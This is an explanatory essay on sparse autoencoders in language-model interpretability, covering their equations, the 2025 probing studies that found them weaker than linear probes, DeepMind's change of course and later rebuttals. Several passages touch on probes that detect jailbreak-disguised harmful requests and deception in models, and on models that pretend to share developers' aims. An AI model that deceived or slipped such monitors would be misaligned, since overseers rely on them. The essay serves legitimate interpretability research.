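# How defenders of sparse autoencoders answered the negative results of 2024 and 2025

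## What a sparse autoencoder does and what was hoped of it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can read. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by taking its computations apart. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all worked seriously on SAEs. Then several studies found that simpler methods did better at detecting and steering concepts the researchers had picked in advance, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on the method. Defenders have been replying since. People wanted SAEs for several different purposes, and how good the replies are depends partly on which purpose one has in mind.

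The papers that set out those hopes date from 2022 to 2024. They cover models ranging from one-layer toys to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all generations behind current ones. The basic equations are less dated.

### Why neurons are hard to read

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and at each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. The obvious way to interpret activations, looking for what the texts that make each neuron fire have in common, often fails because those texts are unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron "polysemantic".

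The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. If each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, a space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Using these extra directions causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, concepts with overlapping directions look faintly present too. Interference is low if most concepts are absent most of the time, because overlapping concepts are then rarely present together.

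In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They gave a network five made-up concepts of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the concepts were present nearly all the time, the network stored the two most important ones in directions at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When the concepts were rare, it stored more than two, in directions that overlapped. The experimenters had a complete list of the concepts because they had made them up, but nobody has such a list for a real language model. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of the toy networks' behaviour would carry over to real models.

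Superposition may not fully explain why neurons mix concepts. Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition, and found that the neurons still mixed concepts. Training can favour such neurons because they give better predictions. Suppose four equally common contexts each call for a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. After this work, the group stopped trying to build models with interpretable neurons and looked for interpretable directions in ordinary models.

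### The equations

An SAE looks for those directions without any labels. It takes in an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, turns it into a longer list $z$ of $n$ numbers, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the standard version is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

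$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first line is the encoder. Each entry of $z$ is one latent, and each latent has a row of weights in $W_{\text{enc}}$ that measures how far $x$ points in a certain direction; ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. The second line is the decoder. Each latent also has a direction of its own, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activity, plus a fixed offset. The third line is the loss that training drives down. It adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the total activity of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much error the SAE may accept in exchange for a sparser list. (The decoder directions need a fixed length, or some equivalent correction. Otherwise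 training can dodge the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions huge.)

SAEs differ mainly in how they keep the list sparse. The L1 version described above penalizes each latent in proportion to its activation, which pushes weak latents to zero. A TopK version needs no penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0, the average number of latents active on a token, is fixed at $k$. A JumpReLU version learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

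SAEs grew quickly. Bricken and colleagues focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on a layer of 512 neurons. Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

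### Three concepts in two dimensions

A case small enough to do by hand shows the machinery at work. Let a model have two neurons and three concepts, stored as directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If a text contains only the second concept, with strength 2, the activations are $x = 2d_2$, or about $(-1,\ 1.73)$. The first neuron's activation is −1, but it would also be −1 if the text contained only the third concept at the same strength, so that value alone doesn't determine which of the two is present.

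An SAE for this example has three latents, whose encoder and decoder directions are $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, and all its offsets are zero. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction and gets −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns the negatives into zeros, leaving $z = (0, 2, 0)$, so only the correct latent, the second, is active. The decoder computes $2d_2$, which equals $x$.

If the first two concepts appear together, both at strength 2, the autoencoder does worse. The activations are $(1,\ 1.73)$ and the encoder gets 1, 1 and −2. The right two latents fire, but at half their proper strength, so the rebuilt vector is half as long as it should be. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, their directions cancel, the activations are zero, and no method could recover anything. The scheme works only because the concepts rarely appear together.

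The L1 penalty also lowers a latent's activity, even in the easy case. With one latent of activity $f$ to account for $2d_2$, the loss is $(2-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. A fully trained L1 version therefore always gives a little less than the true strength. Gao and colleagues cited this shrinkage as one of their reasons for preferring TopK, which would give 2 with $k = 1$.

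The example assumes that the SAE already has the right directions. A real SAE has to learn them by minimizing a loss that doesn't measure whether they are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could assign a separate latent to every possible activation vector. It would then reconstruct every vector perfectly but reveal no structure. Templeton and colleagues also listed the gap between the loss and interpretability among their limitations. They used the loss as a proxy for interpretability and had no principled way to tell how good a proxy it was.

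### How a latent gets its description

Training produces a few thousand to a few million latents, identified only by number. A person can guess what a latent responds to by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but can't do this for millions of latents, so researchers use a language model instead. This is called auto-interpretation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, adapted a procedure that OpenAI had devised for neurons. They ran 50,000 short fragments of web text through the model under study and recorded the latent's activity on every token. They took the 20 fragments with the highest activity, showed five of them to GPT-4 and asked it what the latent responds to. They then gave this description to GPT-3.5, which predicted the latent's activity, token by token, on five more high-activity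 fragments and five random ones. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

On average, SAE latents scored well above neurons and above the directions that older statistical methods find, though the advantage shrank in later layers. Individual scores were modest. The first five latents in one SAE, which were in arbitrary order, included "legal terms and court case references" at 0.19, "actions performed by a subject or object" at −0.11, and one for the letter W at 0.55.

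A description can also score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well although it was far too broad, and they expected this sort of error to get worse as latents became more specific. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team judged auto-interpretation useful but prone to systematic bias. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) still reported no consensus on how to choose the texts for writing and scoring descriptions. A latent's label is therefore a hypothesis, and when a latent labelled "sadness" misses sad texts, the error may be in the label rather than the latent.

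### The linear probe

The older way to find a concept in a model's activations starts from the concept. One collects texts that have it and texts that lack it, labels them, runs them through the model, and fits a simple classifier to the activations:

$$p(\text{concept present}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training a linear probe means adjusting the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ until the predictions match the labels. In the two-neuron example, a probe trained for the second concept would end up with a $w$ pointing roughly along $d_2$, without any information about the other two concepts. Researchers had been probing language models for years before SAEs, and had shown, for instance, that a linear probe can easily read a word's part of speech from the word's activations.

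Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that SAE researchers start with components and look for the role each plays, whereas researchers using probes start with a role and look for a component that fills it. Both methods have weaknesses, and Olah (2023) describes the standard worry about probes in *Interpretability Dreams*. In an image model, the layer just before the one that detects dog heads has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that earlier layer will appear to find a dog-head detector, because those features together predict a dog head, even though the model has not yet combined them.

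The practical drawback of probes is that they need labelled data. Templeton and colleagues argued that an SAE only has to be trained once to yield millions of directions, after which a prompt or two is usually enough to find a relevant one, while every new probe may need its own dataset. In a small comparison, they also built probes for a few concepts from the same handful of examples they had used to pick out the latent, subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them, and in most cases could not steer the model with them as intended. This is a weak test, since a supervised method ought to do worst with so few examples, and Templeton and colleagues left open whether the advantage would matter in practice. When others later trained probes on proper datasets, the probes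 did better than SAEs.

### Four hopes

The early papers tend to run together four hopes that do not stand or fall together.

One hope was that SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, which is impossible for a model of its kind. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was among those active just before the reply. When they forced that latent to twice its maximum activity, the model instead produced the word and explained that it could not forget. They wrote that they might not have predicted such a latent in advance, and so would not have built a probe for it. They also cited a dispute over a small model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers had assumed it would track black and white pieces, but it tracked the current player's pieces and the opponent's. Templeton and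 colleagues argued that an SAE would not have depended on that assumption. But it might not have found the right answer either. In a 2024 report that they cite, Robert Aizi found that SAEs recovered only 9 of 180 board-state concepts in an Othello model.

Another hope was that each latent would represent its concept cleanly, being active whenever the concept is present and only then, and affecting the model's output accordingly. Bricken and colleagues made a careful case for a latent that responds to Arabic script. Such script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. The latent did miss some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", where a different latent was active instead (an early example of latents splitting concepts and absorbing one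 another). Bricken and colleagues expected that clean latents would let them monitor a model for a particular concept and change its behaviour predictably. The best-known demonstration of changing behaviour is from Templeton and colleagues, who set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum and got a model that described itself as the bridge.

A more demanding hope was to decompose the activations completely, so that the latents covered everything the model represents. The papers that raised this hope also gave reasons to doubt it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in a small model with the SAE's version of them, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even with an SAE of 34 million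 latents. Rarer concepts in the training text needed larger SAEs before they got a latent. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working latents. They thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of a complete set, and that finding everything with existing methods would take far more computing power than training the model had.

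The largest hope depends on having a complete list of the concepts a model represents. Cunningham and colleagues call this hope "enumerative safety" and an "ambitious dream"; Elhage and colleagues had given the reasoning a year earlier. Testing cannot show that a model will never deceive anyone, because there is always an input that nobody tried. With a complete list, however, one could make claims about all of the model's concepts, including dangers nobody had anticipated. Elhage and colleagues note that any model that knows much about the world will have some representation of deception, so one would have to show that the relevant concepts play no part in certain computations, not that they are missing from the list. Olah called this line of work a "north star" and in the same passage gave it a significant chance of not working.

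Enumerative safety needs nearly everything else to go right, because a dangerous concept could sit in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or behind a latent whose description is too narrow. Discovery needs much less. The missing boroughs don't undermine the internal-conflict latent, which Templeton and colleagues could test by experiment once they had noticed it. Monitoring a model for one known danger falls between the two. It needs a latent that fires reliably on that danger, but not a complete list of concepts. Because the danger is already known, one can also collect labels and train a probe.

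## The probing results and DeepMind's change of course

When researchers know which concept they want to detect, they can train one classifier on the raw activations and another on an SAE's latents, then compare them on new examples. Two teams published such comparisons in early 2025, and the classifiers trained on latents did worse in both. Neither team was hostile to SAEs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, worked on both projects, and most of the SAEs tested came from Gemma Scope, a collection DeepMind had trained and released publicly.

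An SAE computes its latents from the model's activations and loses some information in the process, so the latents contain nothing about a text that the activations don't. Given plenty of clean, labelled examples, a probe on the raw activations should do at least as well as one on the latents. Proponents of SAEs hoped they would help when data was scarcer or less clean. A linear probe has thousands of weights to set, and with only twenty examples, many settings will fit, including some that rely on coincidences in the sample. If a single latent already represents the concept, the classifier only has to find that latent. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of built-in preference an inductive bias, and proponents hoped that a good one would outweigh the lost information.

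### A toolkit with and without SAE probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are easy, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room" or whether a named athlete plays basketball. It is much less clear that any single concept in the model would settle others, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The researchers ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and recorded the activations on the last token at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best.

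To build an SAE probe, they passed those activations through an SAE and gave each latent $i$ a score:

$$s_i = \lvert m_i^{\text{yes}} - m_i^{\text{no}} \rvert$$

Here $m_i^{\text{yes}}$ is the latent's average activity on the training examples where the answer is yes, and $m_i^{\text{no}}$ its average on those where the answer is no. A latent that averages 3.0 on the yes examples and 0.5 on the no examples scores 2.5. They kept the $k$ latents with the highest scores and fitted a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as an ordinary linear probe, to those latents alone. They used $k = 16$ for probes that a person could inspect and $k = 128$ for performance. The SAEs had roughly 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, each in the version with the highest L0, because those versions had done best in a preliminary run. (That run used test scores, a small leak of information which, if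 anything, helped the SAE probes.)

They compared these with five baselines that used the raw activations: logistic regression; logistic regression on only the directions along which the activations vary most; a nearest-neighbour method, which labels a text by the most similar training examples; XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees; and a small neural network. They chose from ten settings for each baseline. They scored every classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random yes example above a random no example. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

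Anyone who trains a large number of SAE probes and reports whichever does best on the test data will find some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a practitioner who has to commit to a method first. They picked the baseline with the highest AUC on held-out validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the list of candidates, picked again, and took the difference:

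$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{baselines and SAE probes}) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{baselines alone})$$

They call this the "quiver of arrows" test, because it measures how much adding SAE probes helps a practitioner who already has several other methods. Adding them can lower test performance. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.93 on validation data and 0.92 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.94 and 0.90. A practitioner who has both picks the SAE probe for its higher validation score and loses 0.02 on the test data. The test is therefore slightly biased against SAEs, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, because every extra candidate is another chance of a lucky validation score. But they also compared the best SAE probe with logistic regression directly, and the SAE probe still did worse on average.

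In ordinary conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers had expected roughly this result, and they next tested conditions that were supposed to favour SAEs.

### Scarce, lopsided and mislabelled data

For scarce data, they repeated the test with 20 training-set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. For class imbalance, they varied the share of yes examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any of these settings. The reason wasn't that the procedure ignored them, since it picked SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets at some settings. (With very few examples that number means little. Several methods would get a perfect validation score, and ties went to the SAE.)

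To test label noise, the researchers flipped up to half of the labels at random. This also corrupted the validation labels, which could no longer guide the choice of probe, so they compared logistic regression with one fixed SAE probe that used 128 latents from the smallest SAE. The SAE probe had the higher AUC in many individual cases, but it did worse on average and performed poorly as the noise increased.

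The same four tests on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the same overall result. They used TopK SAEs from a separate collection, which makes it less likely that a quirk of Gemma Scope explains the result. With Llama, a few datasets clearly favoured SAE probes, which had not happened with Gemma.

An October 2024 report from Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a biology task when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that most of the advantage from this pooling disappeared once the baseline could also use the whole prompt, though people still disagree about which comparison is fair.

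### The "living room" latent

The last of the hard conditions was an out-of-distribution test, in which the test data differ systematically from the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on eight of the datasets, using only Gemma. They translated three of the datasets into another language. In three about historical figures, they altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. For the other two, they used existing versions that were deliberately harder. Logistic regression generally held up better than the SAE probe, the opposite of what one would expect from the inductive-bias argument.

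The SAE probes may have done badly on shifted data because they relied on irrelevant latents that happened to predict the answer in training. To test this, the researchers took three tasks where the SAE probe had done badly, had a language model rank the top eight latents by how relevant their descriptions seemed, and dropped the least relevant ones. This raised AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of the tasks and did not help in the third. The gains were much smaller than the losses the researchers were trying to explain.

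The other explanation was that even the relevant latents did not generalize, and a clear example comes from the "living room" dataset. The best latent for that dataset was described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". Used alone, it had an AUC of 0.99 on the English sentences but 0.64 on the same sentences in French. The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, and the latent was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French.

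A latent for the English words "living room" might be a good latent with a misleading description, and the model may well have others that respond to the French. In that case the SAE would not have learned something false, but anyone who had picked the latent to watch for a concept still could not have told from its description or its English score that it would do poorly on French. Nor could they have used the descriptions to find a better choice. Of the eight candidates, the one that did best on French, at 0.65, was described as being about scientific experiments and laboratory equipment. Kantamneni and colleagues did not look into why.

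Eight datasets are a small sample, and translation is an especially hard shift for a latent tied to particular English words. The result from the other conditions is based on far more data. Kantamneni and colleagues called their work a single datapoint on the usefulness of SAEs, not a wholesale critique. They also questioned their own test, since even a list of the model's true concepts might give only a mild advantage over ordinary probing. They suggested looking at cases where the true concepts are known.

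Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did something close to that in *SynthSAEBench*. They generated artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space, with each direction representing a concept. Some concepts tended to occur together, and others occurred only when a more general one was present. They then trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and treated each latent as a detector for the concept it matched best, so the SAEs were not penalized for concepts they had no room for. The latents were still poor detectors. Every concept was a direction in the activations by construction, so missing concepts cannot explain the failure, at least in this artificial setting.

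Better SAE designs have so far made little difference on the 113-dataset benchmark. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tested a new design on two smaller models and found only marginal gains over existing SAEs.

### Detecting harmful intent

DeepMind's own experiment examined a single task in more detail. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published it in March 2025 in a collection of informal research notes. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, SAEs should already make something new possible. They wanted a task that people cared about for reasons other than interpretability, and chose detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. The label depended only on the request, regardless of whether the model complied.

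The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The out-of-distribution data came from different collections and included prompts that sound toxic but are innocent. The team disguised some of the harmful requests in both sets with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. Some of these alterations appeared only in the out-of-distribution set. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test. The model was the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

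They expected a linear probe to do better on familiar data and a sparse probe, which uses only a few latents, to do better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, however faint, and some of those patterns will hold only in the training set, by chance. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer of these chance patterns.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. A probe using one latent from the original SAEs could not fit the training set. With about 20 latents, a probe fitted the training set and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but it did worse on the out-of-distribution prompts, where the team had expected sparse probes to be strongest. Choosing the latents by a different method gave similar results.

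The DeepMind team suspected that the SAEs' training data was at fault. They had trained the chat SAEs on the chat model's activations, but with ordinary text as input instead of conversations. Finetuning the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and the best single latents then came close to the probe's performance in some cases. Training new SAEs from scratch on conversations worked about as well as finetuning.

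To help locate the problem, the team also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe can draw on every active latent, so it does not suffer from a bad choice of latents or from having too few. It scored only 0.0018 below a probe on the real activations on familiar test data, but 0.048 below on out-of-distribution data. Finetuning the SAE reduced the latter gap only to 0.039. The SAE had evidently discarded information that matters mainly for unfamiliar prompts. This is more worrying than the sparse-probe result for anyone hoping to use SAEs as a complete account of the activations.

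The linear probe scored 0.999, so the SAE probes could tie or lose but could hardly win. Smith and colleagues would have counted a near tie as encouraging, but the SAE probes did not come that close. The SAEs had also given the linear probe some help. Early on, the team saw from the latents that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and it cleaned up such differences before running the comparison. A linear probe trained on the original data might have learned to look for question marks.

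The team offered several explanations for the failure and guessed that more than one was correct. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. It may depend heavily on what the people who labelled the data regard as harmful, although it would then be surprising that a linear probe generalised so well. The SAEs may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or the latents for accidental patterns may have been as clean as those for relevant ones, so that restricting a probe to a few latents did not favour the relevant ones. Better SAEs might fix the second problem but not the others. The team could not tell from their data which explanations were right, and they were less sure than before that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

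### Probes in use

Smith and colleagues found it most immediately useful that probes worked so well with so little compute. Later that year, Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes".

A score of 0.999 probably overstates how well probes on raw activations work, however. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's commercial models. Existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones, so the team had to devise new designs. The best of these roughly matched a language model that had been told to classify the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes on raw activations can therefore also fail when the data changes, and they still do little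 to stop an attacker who keeps adapting. Google nevertheless now uses probes based on this work as a safety measure in Gemini.

### What DeepMind concluded

Smith and colleagues announced that the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They no longer believed that a little more work on SAEs would make models easy to interpret, and they thought the field had probably invested too much in the method. They had similar doubts about closely related methods such as transcoders, which use sparse units to predict a later layer's output from an earlier layer's activations.

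The DeepMind team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious behaviour in models, and did not say that everyone should stop working on them. They said it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They advised people still working on SAEs to study the known flaws and try to fix them, and to spend less time on getting better reconstruction from fewer active latents. They left open a return to SAEs if the core problems were solved. Meanwhile, they planned to study how training changes a model, models deliberately built to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

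The DeepMind team based its decision on more than the harmful-intent experiment, calling its probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It also weighed the results on the 113 datasets, SAEs' failures at steering models and removing dangerous knowledge from them, and a finding by the safety organisation Apollo Research that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. It had more general complaints about latents that miss cases they should catch and weak activity that seems meaningless. The team also considered a few successes, mostly on narrow problems. In one, SAEs helped stop a model from writing regular expressions (a compact notation for search patterns), a concept simple enough that an SAE could be expected to have a latent for it. The team saw more promise in using SAEs to audit models and to suggest hypotheses about collections of text.

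Their summary of this evidence was more favorable to SAEs than the source in one respect. They understood Kantamneni and colleagues to have found an advantage for sparse probes when the labels are highly corrupted, but the published paper reports no such advantage on average.

The combined evidence persuaded Nanda. He said on X that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, later copied the exchange beneath the post. Nanda would not have minded if the SAEs had scored slightly worse than the linear probe, but the large gap bothered him because it implied that they had failed to find the right concept, or that the model did not use harmful intent as a concept. He thought the results counted against the hopes for clean latents and a complete decomposition, but not against the hope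 of discovering unexpected concepts. Marks denied that sparse probing tested either of the first two hopes. Nanda said people within DeepMind also disagreed about how much weight the probing experiment deserved.

The team revisited the decision in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wrote that they had cut back "not because we thought the technique was useless", but because its usefulness did not justify the resources the field was devoting to it. They criticised their earlier work for tracking reconstruction and sparsity, from which they had learned little about what SAEs could do. They now thought they had been mostly wrong to predict that sparse probes would work better on unfamiliar data. They mentioned one counterexample, in which SAEs were better at detecting personal information, though not when the data were only in English. Their rule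 of thumb was that SAEs are good for finding things nobody was looking for, but that once you know what you want to study, it is better to build a dataset for it.

Later that month Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a free collection of SAEs and transcoders, with over a trillion parameters in total, for every size of its Gemma 3 models. In the announcement, the company recommends them for investigating unexpected behaviour and auditing AI agents, but does not propose them as a replacement for probes.

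## Whether probing tests what a sparse autoencoder is for

Neel Nanda had treated DeepMind's harmful-intent result as evidence against the hope that SAEs would provide clean latents and a complete decomposition. Sam Marks replied that even an SAE that provided both might not yield sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary linear probes. If he is right, the failure of sparse probes is not evidence that the SAE is imperfect.

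### What a perfect SAE could still get wrong

Suppose an SAE breaks a model's activations into latents that people can understand, with nothing missing. A classifier restricted to a few of those latents will do better on unfamiliar data only if rules built from a few sensible concepts generalise better than rules that draw on everything. Marks pointed out that this condition is a claim about classifiers. One could test it without an SAE, or even without a neural network, and good latents don't guarantee it. He thought the claim might have been true, though the arguments for it were weak, and he was grateful to DeepMind for checking. He objected to the team counting the negative result against SAEs in particular.

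He objected only to experiments that use the SAE just to make the probe sparse. He accepted an experiment as a fair test if a person uses their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use or must ignore. Kantamneni and colleagues had come close to this by having a language model discard the least relevant latents. They saw small gains, but tried it on only three tasks.

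A label that depends on many concepts shows how a perfect SAE could fail. Suppose that 40 latents are perfectly clean, vary independently and by equal amounts, and that a text counts as harmful when their total $S$ is high. A sparse probe may use only five of them, and the best it can do is add those five up to get $T$. If each latent has variance $v$, the covariance of $T$ and $S$ is $5v$, because the other 35 latents contribute nothing to it. The correlation is then

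$$\mathrm{corr}(T,S)=\frac{5v}{\sqrt{5v}\,\sqrt{40v}}=\sqrt{\frac{5}{40}}\approx 0.35$$

If both sums follow a bell curve and half the texts count as harmful, the sparse probe has an AUC of about 0.66. Using 20 latents raises the AUC only to 0.83. A linear probe on the raw activations isn't limited this way, because a single direction can capture all 40 concepts.

This doesn't quite match DeepMind's results, since its sparse probes with about 20 latents fell behind only on unfamiliar prompts. The example produces that pattern if the 40 latents tend to occur together in the training data but vary independently in the new data. If any two latents have a correlation of 0.5 in the training data, the sum of five correlates with the sum of all 40 at 0.92. In the new data that correlation drops to 0.35, although every latent is as accurate as before.

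The calculation shows only that this could happen. DeepMind did not establish that harmful intent is spread over dozens of concepts in Gemma. The example is also a weaker objection to the comparison on 113 datasets, where the larger probes used 128 latents and could have included all 40.

### The information argument

Another defence is that SAE probes could not have won a fair contest with plenty of data, because the latents $z$ hold nothing about a label $y$ that the activations $x$ don't:

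$$I(z;y)\le I(x;y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The two sides are equal only if the SAE has discarded nothing that bears on the label. Latents can therefore help a classifier only by making information easier to find or use.

A reader commenting on the post by Smith and colleagues took the argument further, writing that SAEs are basically linear, so a probe on latents can learn only some of the rules that a linear probe can learn. That goes too far, because the encoder sets negative values to zero, which is not a linear operation.

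The earlier example of three concepts in two dimensions shows why the step matters. With one concept present at strength 2, the activations are (2, 0), (−1, 1.73) or (−1, −1.73). With none present, they are (0, 0). A linear probe on the activations can't detect whether any concept is present, although they contain the same information as the latents. The three points average to (0, 0), so the probe's score at (0, 0) is always the average of its scores at those points, and no cut-off can separate it from all three. A probe on the latents can add them up, which gives 2 when one concept is present and 0 when none is.

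*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem is serious in large models. It estimates that if a model had a million concepts, with 100 active at once, a non-linear method could recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear one would need about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000 dimensions.

To test the idea, they made artificial activations from known concepts and tested on combinations of concepts kept out of the training data. The label depended on a single concept. One method used the true concept directions and searched separately for the few concepts that best accounted for each activation vector. A classifier trained on its output was about 97% accurate on the unseen combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When the method had to learn the directions, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, against 83% for a linear probe,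 but it did worse than the probe when there were many more. SAEs had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

So a good enough decomposition can generalise better than a linear probe, at least when the label is a single concept. Marks had said only that it might not do so, and a label spread over many concepts is still a problem for sparse probes. But the experiment weakens the defence of existing SAEs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attributed the SAEs' failure mainly to the directions they had learned, because replacing the encoder with the slower method while keeping those directions did not close the gap.

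The differences were small on real activations. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, the slower method with its own learned directions averaged 95.8% accuracy, a linear probe 95.6% and an SAE 94.6%. All of these tests used data similar to the training data, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results on artificial data also point to a fault in current SAEs, since a perfect SAE would detect the concepts it covers in that data without error. The researchers scored detectors by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. Linear probes averaged 0.974, and the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Letting more latents fire caught more cases but also caused more false alarms. The SAEs had a quarter as many latents as there were concepts, which makes a latent more likely to mix several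 concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count this shortage of latents as part of the problem to be solved, because they expect SAEs for real models to be too small as well.

### What the probing results do measure

DeepMind gave four explanations for its result, two of which would apply even to a perfect SAE. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, and latents for accidental patterns may be as clean as those for the real signal. The other two explanations are flaws in the SAE, which may have learned some concepts badly or missed them entirely.

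Marks's objection does not apply to DeepMind's linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction. That probe was not sparse, and it still did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the real activations. A complete decomposition would have lost nothing, so this result counts against the hope that SAEs can decompose activations completely, however the sparse-probe results are interpreted.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar gap in a linear probe that detects deception in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Removing the 50 latents that best reproduced the probe's output flipped 32.7% of its predictions on the SAE's reconstruction but only 2.1% on the raw activations. On the raw activations, the probe did not need those latents and could apparently use information that the reconstruction lacked.

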